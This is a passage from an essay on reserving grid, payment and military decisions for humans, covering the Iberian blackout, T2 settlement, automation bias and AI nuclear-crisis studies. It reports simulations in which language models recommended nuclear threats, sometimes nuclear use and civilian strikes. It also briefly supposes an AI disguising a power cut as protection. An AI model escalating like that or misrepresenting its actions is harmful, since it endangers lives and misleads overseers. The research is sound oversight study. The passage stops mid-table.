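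The cause was high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage.

Twice shortly after noon, the flow of power across the grid swung back and forth for several minutes. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the swings but also raised the voltage, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. By 12:32 the grid seemed to have settled.

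The timeline below combines POWER Magazine's account with the one in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise. Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
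| 12:33:17–18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first disconnection, and another 19 seconds before the second. After that, the losses came about a second apart.

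Manual control of Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, made the problem worse. Operators had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and nobody had time to connect the rest. According to POWER Magazine, the panel recommended automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) instead describes a milder recommendation to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach.

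Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, blamed the power plants, arguing that its own reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that the plants were supposed to provide. The panel found that several large conventional plants had provided less of this control than the rules required. Both failures probably mattered, since the panel found that several causes had combined. According to pv magazine, operators also could not see in real time how far the plants' supply of reactive power fell short of what the grid needed.

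Automation failed as well. Emergency systems disconnected customers as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Some plants also disconnected too early because their owners had set protective equipment below the required thresholds.

So human authority was of almost no use in the last minute and a half, but the grid was vulnerable because of earlier human decisions about relay settings, the rules for renewable plants and how many conventional plants would run that day. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south, where the failure began, according to slides from a Cambridge talk published by EPRG (2026), an energy research group. The panel's simulations suggest that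 a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Operators could have provided some of that margin by scheduling more plants to run, a decision they would have had hours to consider.

The blackout is a strong argument for automating the fastest layers, but not for giving AI authority over dispatch. A fixed rule that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold does not need AI, and ENTSO-E (2026) says the technology for the panel's recommendations already exists. The voltage had been varying noticeably since the morning, so AI might have helped by spotting earlier that the grid was weak. But a warning that early would have left time for a person to decide what to do.

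People also had many decisions to make while restoring power. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at about 4 a.m. Several attempts to restart regions on their own failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. This work takes practice, and the security agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. That is a reason to let people make some routine decisions even if software would make them slightly better.

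### Which decisions to reserve

A rule reserving power grid decisions for humans would work best if it covered slow decisions with serious consequences, such as which plants to start, whether to raise a line's safety limit, how to restart the grid after a blackout, and whether to deliberately cut off customers.

Disconnecting customers is probably the best candidate for a decision reserved for humans. When power runs short, somebody has to choose which districts go dark, and that choice is about the public as well as engineering. The rule could be fairly simple: "Only a certified system operator may order the disconnection of customers, except where automatic protection acts to prevent an immediate collapse." The exception would have to be limited to equipment whose settings a person had approved in advance. Otherwise, an AI system could disconnect a district and describe it as protection.

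A rule that only humans may give dispatch orders would change little at first, because human operators already give them. Its purpose would be to stop companies from gradually handing the job to AI agents as the agents improved.

Requiring a person to approve every five-minute dispatch would be much less useful. An operator who approved 288 solutions a day would seldom have a reason to reject one, and approval could easily become a habit. It would be better to let the software run and have the operator set the limits it must respect, with the power to override it. But if an AI system recommends thousands of new line limits every hour and the operator accepts them all, she has not really set them.

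### Disconnecting data centres

Data centres have made it more urgent to decide whose power to cut. NERC (2026) warned in an alert to the industry that demand from computing could grow exponentially over the next four years, and set out immediate steps to reduce the risk to the grid.

Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, gives the state's grid operator, ERCOT, new powers over large customers. The main threshold is 75 MW at a single site, though the state's regulator can lower it. The law provides three ways to reduce demand.

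The first is a paid service through which ERCOT can pay large customers to reduce their demand ahead of an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. The customers must keep their demand down until the emergency ends or they can safely return to normal use.

ERCOT can also tell the local utility to make some large customers either switch to their own generators or cut their demand, but only after it has used nearly all the other services available to it in the market. This applies to large customers with enough backup generation on site to meet at least half of their demand. A data centre with enough backup power could therefore obey the order and keep its computers running.

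The strongest legal power applies when ERCOT has to impose blackouts. For most customers that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 2025, the utility must have a procedure for cutting their demand during these blackouts and must install any necessary equipment before connecting them. The utility should coordinate with the customer where feasible, but the law does not require the customer's consent. The law exempts certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities.

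The state's regulator is still working out some of the details. In March 2026 it published a draft rule on connecting these large customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

These powers are meant to protect the grid, not to stop a dangerous AI system, and whether electricity gives people leverage over AI is a separate question. The law gives the powers to ERCOT as an organisation and does not require a person to use them. Adding that requirement would do little harm, because an operator will usually have had time to decide by the time an emergency has used up the other market services.

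National rules are following. NERC's proposed standards for data centres passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM, which runs the largest American grid, sent separate proposals to federal regulators (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC also wants a new category of regulated company for computing sites that use at least 20 MW, a much lower threshold than the one in Texas.

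Cutting off a large data centre can endanger the grid. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes an event in which computing sites suddenly stopped drawing power. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to intervene to restore them to normal. Disconnecting a large customer in Spain on 28 April 2025, when the voltage was already too high, could have raised it further. A non-binding NERC guideline, summarised in Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, recommends clearer communication between operators and large customers, and possibly controls on how quickly demand can change. An operator could still decide to cut off a data centre, but software would probably have to reduce its demand in steps, slowly enough for power plants to adjust.

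## Could payment settlement be reserved for humans?

Settlement is the final transfer of money between banks that completes a payment. Large payments settle on the books of a central bank, where computers move the money without a person approving each transfer. Reserving settlement for humans would therefore mean adding people to the process. As in power grids, this is impractical for fast, routine decisions, but people could keep making several of the slower ones.

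### One payment through T2

T2 is the euro area's system for large payments. It settles each payment separately and, if possible, at once. The American equivalent is Fedwire.

Suppose a carmaker in Stuttgart owes €40 million to a battery maker in Turin. One employee enters the payment and a second approves it. The carmaker's bank checks that the money is there, and its software compares the names with sanctions lists and looks for signs of fraud. If the software finds a possible match, somebody at the bank looks at the payment. Otherwise, the payment probably goes through without anyone at the bank seeing it.

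The bank must then decide when to send the payment. It pays from its account at the central bank and may run short if it sends all its payments at once. Its cash manager may therefore hold back less urgent payments until money arrives from other banks (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*). Simple rule-based programs already make many of these choices for small payments.

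When the order reaches T2, T2 checks the bank's account. If the account has enough money, T2 settles the payment immediately. If not, the payment joins a queue, where urgent payments go ahead of normal ones and the bank can still cancel it. T2 rejects any payment it has not settled by the end of the day. Rejections are rare. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives monthly averages of 4 to 74 rejected payments a day.

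To settle the payment, T2 subtracts €40 million from the German bank's account and adds it to the Italian bank's. The Italian bank then credits the battery maker. In the decision chain, the carmaker authorises the payment, T2 executes it, and the central bank only supplies the system.

### Finality

Once T2 has settled the payment, it is final. The German bank cannot take the money back, even if the carmaker made a mistake or the bank fails that afternoon. The carmaker can ask for a refund or go to court, but any refund is a new payment.

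Finality lets the Italian bank spend the €40 million straight away. It might pay a Spanish bank with it, which then pays a French one. If the first payment could be undone an hour later, each of these banks might be unable to cover its own payments, so all of them would have to wait before spending any money they received. T2 settles payments worth a year of the euro area's economic output in about eight working days, which would be very hard without finality.

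Finality also makes settlement a chokepoint, because a payment can be stopped before it settles but usually not afterward. Banks that owe each other large sums want to be paid in central bank money, because a claim on another commercial bank is worth less if that bank fails. But not every payment needs T2. If the carmaker and the battery maker used the same bank, that bank could move the money on its own books.

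### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used its access to SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. They sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out about $951 million from Bangladesh's account there.

The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. One sent $20 million towards a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the thieves had misspelled "Foundation" as "Fandation". A bank handling the transfer queried the spelling, and Bangladesh got that money back. The other four sent $81 million to a bank branch in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

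The remaining 30 orders, worth about $850 million, failed largely by luck. The Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also part of the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. The screening software flagged the word, and staff in New York examined the orders more closely.

The thieves chose dates when the banks would be slow to respond. They sent the orders on a Thursday night in Dhaka, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday. By the time staff there understood what had happened, New York had closed for the weekend, and Monday was a holiday in Manila. On Tuesday, people withdrew most of the money from the branch, although Bangladesh Bank had asked it to stop the payments.

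The orders carried valid credentials, which proved that they came from Bangladesh Bank's system but not that an authorized person had sent them. Requiring a person in New York to approve large payments would not have been enough, because that person would have seen a properly authenticated order from a central bank. The New York Fed sent questions about some of the orders, but nobody in Dhaka answered in time. A useful rule would have held the money until someone at Bangladesh Bank confirmed each order by another route, such as a phone call.

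### Why people cannot approve every payment

In 2025, T2 settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, together worth €1,932.8 billion. It accepts ordinary payments from 2:30 a.m. to 6 p.m., so it settles nearly eight a second on average, and about 17 a second between 7 and 8 a.m. If a person took five minutes to approve each payment, that hour would require about 5,000 people working at once. The whole day's payments would take about 36,000 hours of work, or 4,500 people on eight-hour shifts.

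Fedwire is larger, settling more than $4.7 trillion a day, according to a 2025 Federal Reserve announcement on Business Wire. Its average transfer that year was $5.3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets*. These figures imply nearly 900,000 transfers a day. In 2019 there were 667,929 a day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Service*.

Europe's banks could hire 4,500 people to approve payments, so the number of payments alone doesn't rule this out. A bigger problem is that these people would see only two names, two accounts and an amount. If a carmaker paid a battery supplier, they couldn't tell whether it had ordered any batteries. Their approval would also delay money that other banks were waiting to use.

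Human approval is impossible for instant payments. TIPS, the Eurosystem's separate service for them, settled an average of 2.7 million euro payments a day in 2025, and EU rules require the money to arrive within ten seconds.

A threshold makes the task much smaller. Half of T2's payments are for less than €6,770, and only 9.2% are for more than €1 million. That 9.2% is about 39,700 payments a day, which would need roughly 410 people at five minutes each. They would cover nearly all the money. More than 70% of payments are for €50,000 or less, so all the payments of up to €1 million can add up to at most:

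(70% × 431,067 × €50,000) + (20.8% × 431,067 × €1 million) ≈ €105 billion

This is about 5% of the daily total, so the payments above €1 million carry at least 94% of the value.

Someone at the company or bank that sends the money should approve the payment, because people there can find out whether it is genuine. Many companies and banks already require this. An approval threshold is easy to evade by splitting a payment of €40 million into 41 smaller ones, so the rule also needs a limit on the total that one sender can pay in a day without approval.

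### Which decisions people could keep

| Decision | How often it arises | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a payment | 431,067 times a day | No human approval |
| Release a payment above €1 million | About 39,700 times a day | Approval by the sender or its bank |
| Change the system's rules or software | At planned releases | Approval by named central bank officials |
| Suspend a bank from the system | Rarely | An official's decision, while software may hold payments briefly |
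| Reverse a settled payment | Rarely | A new payment that a person or court orders |
| Shut down the system | In an emergency | Software may pause it, but only a person may restart it |

Changes to the settlement rules are the strongest candidate for reserving to humans, because a rule change can affect every later payment and officials have weeks to study it. An AI system that could change how payments are queued or what counts as a valid instruction would have far more power than one that could send a few payments.

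A human should also decide whether to suspend a bank. Its customers could no longer make many payments, and other banks that were counting on its payments might run short of cash. This is narrower than excluding a whole country's banks from SWIFT, but it could still start a panic.

Shutting a system down is different, because waiting for a person can be the main danger, as the large American share-trading firm Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012. An engineer had missed one of the firm's eight servers when installing new trading software. Old code on that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through.

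In about 45 minutes, the fault led Knight to make more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had full authority to stop the software and could see that something was wrong. But they tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made those fail as well. If the unintended positions had grown at their average rate, an automatic limit of $150 million on them would have stopped the trading in about a minute.

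Knight's trades were in shares, which at that time settled three days later. Knight could not use the delay to back out of most of them, because a trade binds both sides as soon as they make it, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. A stop therefore has to come before the parties commit, which may be well before the money moves.

Software should therefore be allowed to halt payments without human approval, much as a relay disconnects a power line. Restarting them can wait for a person's decision. But automatic stops are also dangerous. T2 settles about €120 billion in an average hour, so an attacker who could trigger a shutdown could cause chaos without stealing anything. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a staff note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), recommends spreading control of such "kill switches" across the payment chain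 and using gradual responses before a complete stop.

People who can restart the system also have to be on duty whenever it is open. Fedwire runs 22 hours a day from Monday to Friday, and it will add Sundays and weekday holidays in 2028 at the earliest, according to OBA's *Fed announces expanded operating days of payment services* (2025). The ECB plans a short weekend session for T2.

### Payments started by AI agents

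Most payment law assumes that an account holder, or someone legally acting for them, has authorised each payment. An AI agent that shops or pays bills may instead have a mandate, or permission to make certain payments within limits. The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a highly autonomous agent can choose when and how to pay, and start a payment within its mandate without further human approval.

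Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the mandate into a digitally signed record. The record identifies the agent and sets out what it may pay for, how much it may spend and under what conditions. Ordinary software then compares each payment with the mandate and rejects any that fall outside it. Visa and Mastercard are testing similar arrangements on their card networks.

For the building firm, this would turn the owner's standing instruction to pay matching invoices under £5,000 into a limit that the agent could not exceed, whether by mistake or because a fraudster had tricked it. She still would not approve each payment, and a fraudster could send several false invoices for £4,900 each. If the agent believed them, every one could fall within the mandate.

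It is often unclear who pays for such a mistake. Davidovic and Tourpe note that, under existing rules, it is hard to determine whether a payment misdirected by a confused agent is unauthorised use or the customer's negligence. A signed mandate helps establish what the customer agreed to, but not whether the agent interpreted it correctly.

Some agents do not use banks. The x402 standard lets a program pay for a single data request in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle on a blockchain, a shared electronic ledger, so a rule for T2 or Fedwire would not cover them. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes pooling agents' money and handling some payments between them internally, which it estimates would cut idle funds by 52–77% compared with separate wallets. Handling payments internally would also leave fewer for any outside settlement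 system to check. So far this matters little, since the Bundesbank says payments by AI agents have only a small share of the market.

### What central banks have said

Central banks have mostly discussed how to use AI safely, without reserving particular decisions for people. Christopher Waller, the Federal Reserve governor who oversees its payment services, said in September 2026 that AI could make payments more efficient and secure but also bring new risks, according to Campbell's *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments* (2026). The Bundesbank warned the same month about manipulation, unclear liability and many similar AI agents acting alike. If thousands of agents all delayed their payments, for example, banks could run short of money at the same time.

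In the most detailed experiment, described in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aldasoro and Desai asked a ChatGPT model to act as a bank's cash manager. In one test it had $10 to spend and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive later. The model held back the small payments to keep enough for the urgent one, as a careful manager might.

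It made similarly sensible choices in other simple tests, and referred suspicious cases to a person. Its answers became a little less consistent as the scenarios became more complicated. The tests were heavily simplified, so the results do not show how a model would handle a real bank's payment queue under strain. But much stronger models have come out since, and the inconsistencies are not a good reason to assume that AI will stay worse than people at this work.

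Aldasoro and Desai also describe five levels of autonomy, from a tool that answers questions to an agent that manages a whole day's payments with minimal oversight. Their tests mainly concern the second level, where the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. They call for human oversight but do not say that AI must be limited to that level. The paper gives their own views, not those of the BIS.

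In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, proposed 12 "sound practices" for banks and other firms that use AI. The FSB (2026) describes them as a menu that firms could apply. They include human oversight but are neither prescriptive nor an international standard, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the advice on oversight. This advice is a realistic response to the volume of payments, but it moves away from reserving decisions for humans.

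### Proposals to keep AI out of settlement

Proposals to bar AI from settlement are at a very early stage. The closest is the IMF staff note by Davidovic and Tourpe, which sets out a design principle, not a draft rule. They divide a payment into three layers. In the first, AI agents work out what the customer wants and propose a payment. In the second, fixed rules determine whether the payment is authorised. The third settles it exactly as instructed, with no AI reinterpreting the order.

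Their reason is that AI agents can give different answers to the same question, while settlement has to be predictable and is very hard to undo. They also want a person to approve agents' high-risk or high-value payments. But they say they are not prescribing policy, and the note does not necessarily represent the IMF's views. They accept that AI could do limited work in the settlement layer, such as checking records, and in one of their examples an agent confirms a compliance check there. No central bank appears to have made the idea a binding rule.

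Keeping AI out of settlement does not reserve it for humans, because in the IMF model ordinary software settles payments, as it does now. If an agent has a valid mandate, its payment can pass through all three layers without anyone seeing it. The separation protects the settlement system from an unpredictable AI system, but it does not ensure that people decide where the money goes.

A stricter rule would have to say which kinds of authority AI may not have. Banning AI from every payment decision would go too far, because banks and card networks already use it to detect fraud, and Visa sells a tool that can approve or decline transfers automatically. A better rule might let AI hold a suspicious payment but require a person to release a large one. It would also need a deadline for reviewing held payments, since an AI system that can freeze a company's money indefinitely has considerable power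 over it.

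## Does the person who approves really decide?

The rules proposed for missile launches, power cuts and large payments all rely on a person saying yes or no at the end. The main objection is that this answer can become a formality. When machines have done everything up to the recommendation, the person will nearly always accept it, so the outcome would usually be the same without her. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what it means for the American president to be "in the loop" if he depends on what others tell him.

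### What a real decision requires

One way to tell whether a person is really deciding is to ask whether she would catch a wrong recommendation from the machine. She is likely to catch it only if she has time to check the recommendation as well as read it, and has some information that did not come through the machine. She must also know both the subject and the ways the machine tends to fail, and be free to refuse without penalty.

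The owner of the building firm meets these conditions when her AI agent proposes paying £4,800 for timber. She can wait until Friday, ring the foreman to ask whether the timber arrived, and judge whether the price is reasonable. Nobody will punish her for holding back the payment. If the foreman doesn't answer, she can only compare the invoice with an order on the same screen, and the agent may have misread both.

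A president under a launch-on-warning policy is in a much worse position to decide. He has only a few minutes, gets nearly all his information from one network, and follows a procedure that pushes him towards launching.

Approval also has a cost, because people sometimes refuse when the machine is right. It is worth having if

errors caught × cost of an error > correct actions blocked × cost of blocking one

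Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent proposes 1,000 payments of £4,800 each and 10 are fraudulent. An owner who rings the foreman might stop 8 of the fraudulent payments, saving £38,400. She might also delay 20 genuine payments, costing perhaps £50 each in phone calls and apologies, or £1,000 in total. An owner who looks only at the screen might stop one fraud. For a ship's gun firing at missiles, the same calculation can favour firing without human approval, because one wrong refusal may sink the ship.

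As the machine improves, the approver has fewer errors to catch and less reason to look for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people wrongly deferred more often to automation that was consistently highly accurate than to automation whose accuracy varied. So someone approving a very reliable system's output may miss most of the few errors it still makes.

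### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and either well tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random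 whether its advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice should contradict the first answer about half the time, so people probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. That is a lot of deference to random advice, but they did not know it was random, and many were guessing too. During practice they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when chance would give 2.5.

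More competent people were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI might therefore make an operator more trusting than no course would. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence more than error.

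Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where a careful person could check the AI's answer against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

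Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. This is encouraging, because an approver should trust a machine in proportion to the evidence that it works. But we can't tell from the study whether military training made the difference, because the cadets answered three years later than the public and were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52%.

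Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people rejected correct AI advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a far more common fault than deference. The 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so about 1,560 of these rounds should have had one. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI only confirmed a correct first answer, and to have counted keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

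The experiments provide little evidence about freedom to refuse, since participants had no commander and faced no penalty for disagreeing. They may also underestimate automation bias, because everyone had to give an answer before seeing the adviser's. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers who routinely see an AI's output before forming their own view gradually change how they review, and that they find this change hard to notice.

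### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had been in the air for only about seven minutes when it was shot down.

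During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated tracking and the equipment for telling friends from enemies went wrong and units habitually relied on the automatic settings. The computer classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

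Telling crews to trust their computers more would have helped in 1988 and done harm in 2003. In both years, the crews needed a little more time and a quick way to check whether the computer was right.

### The school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the American military, combines satellite images with other intelligence and uses machine learning to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Presumably many of those 2,000 examined evidence, so using fewer people may also mean much less independent checking.

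On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

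The public account of the causes therefore rests mainly on what officials told American reporters in September. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news summary, gives the details. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 American analysts noticed that the site's use had changed, but they recorded this in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

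AI's part in the strike is much less certain. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, but the unpublished inquiry leaves the question open. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, though this is an informed opinion rather than a finding. The headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) goes further than the report it relays, because the investigators cited flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI.

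If Petraeus is right, the strike complied with a rule that a person must authorise every attack. But the person who approved it needed to know what analysts had recorded in 2019, and may have had no practical way to find out. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military technology should name the particular system instead of blaming "AI" in general. That is good advice here, because a more capable version of Maven might have made the same mistake without access to the analysts' note.

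Staff who assumed the data were sound because Maven raised no alarm made an error of omission, which is a failure to act because a machine gives no warning. Stein describes the same error in safety reviews, where a system may give no warning only because it cannot detect the problem. Neither experiment with aircraft could measure this error, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. So the best evidence on automation bias does not cover the type of error that officials describe at Minab.

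### What language models recommend in a nuclear crisis

Militaries are also trying out language models that draft plans and rank options. In 2024, researchers found that the models of the time tended to escalate in war games between invented countries and could be more aggressive than human experts. Larger studies have since tested newer models.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on 151 situations written by specialists in international relations. About half concerned a crisis or conflict, and in these the model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about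 380,000 answers.

In the crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would not know whether he had received the model's usual advice. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

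The wording of the question also affected the models' advice. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different doctrines. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the question also said that the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for the other two. A staff officer who writes the question can therefore influence the advice without intending to.

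In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models played national leaders instead of advisers. Three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Payne concluded that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and the most they did under pressure was reduce the level of violence.

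Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero in open-ended games to 75% in games with a time limit, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100% to a third. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A test without a deadline could therefore be a poor guide to a model's advice under launch on warning.

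The design probably made the games more violent. Payne represented accidents by randomly replacing some of the models' choices with more aggressive ones. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents could only escalate a crisis, and happened only after it had reached the nuclear threshold. A game with a winner also rewards different behaviour from a request for advice, which may explain why the models in Jensen and colleagues' study look more restrained.

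Models also differ in the conventional targets they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models, and all three sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. An official who picks one model over another for a planning system therefore makes part of a later commander's decision.

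None of these studies shows that a human leader would follow the model's advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and leave the effect on people's decisions to future research. All the models tested are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop where people worked through a simulated nuclear crisis that included AI-assisted information, but it used a prototype to prompt discussion and did not measure how much the AI changed their choices.

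### Blind spots that accurate information does not remove

A leader could decide badly even if a machine reported every fact correctly. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI can amplify weaknesses people already have. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow as fast as the number of victims.

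In a survey, nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran, which the United States could win either by fighting on or by launching a nuclear strike on a city. The strike would end the war sooner, and no more American troops would die. Support for it fell only four percentage points, from 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians to 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million.

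When Slovic and Lin's participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But support for one strike or the other rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller one, because its 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. Each strike's casualty figure stayed the same, so the change came from the set of options participants saw. For a president, a planner or a language model could draw up that set.

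Slovic and Lin think AI makes this worse by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it because it did not involve AI. Its respondents were also ordinary citizens with no responsibility for the result. The survey is better evidence that people can make poor decisions than that AI makes those decisions worse.

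### How to restore judgement

Defenders of automation can accept most of this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion. People misjudge danger even without machines, as the *Vincennes* crew did, and the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reflects the same worry. Some automatic systems save lives because they do not wait for approval. American F-16s carry software that takes over and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground, and it has saved at least ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

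The F-16 software is a good case for automation because its task is narrow. Avoiding the ground involves no opponent trying to deceive the system, and pulling up by mistake rarely hurts anyone. With a nuclear attack warning, an enemy may try to mislead the system, and a mistaken response could start a nuclear war. People who are bad at a decision can still be worth including if their mistakes differ from the machine's and they are assigned to check its work.

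Several measures might make that checking real. Few have had a proper test.

| Measure | Condition it supports | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
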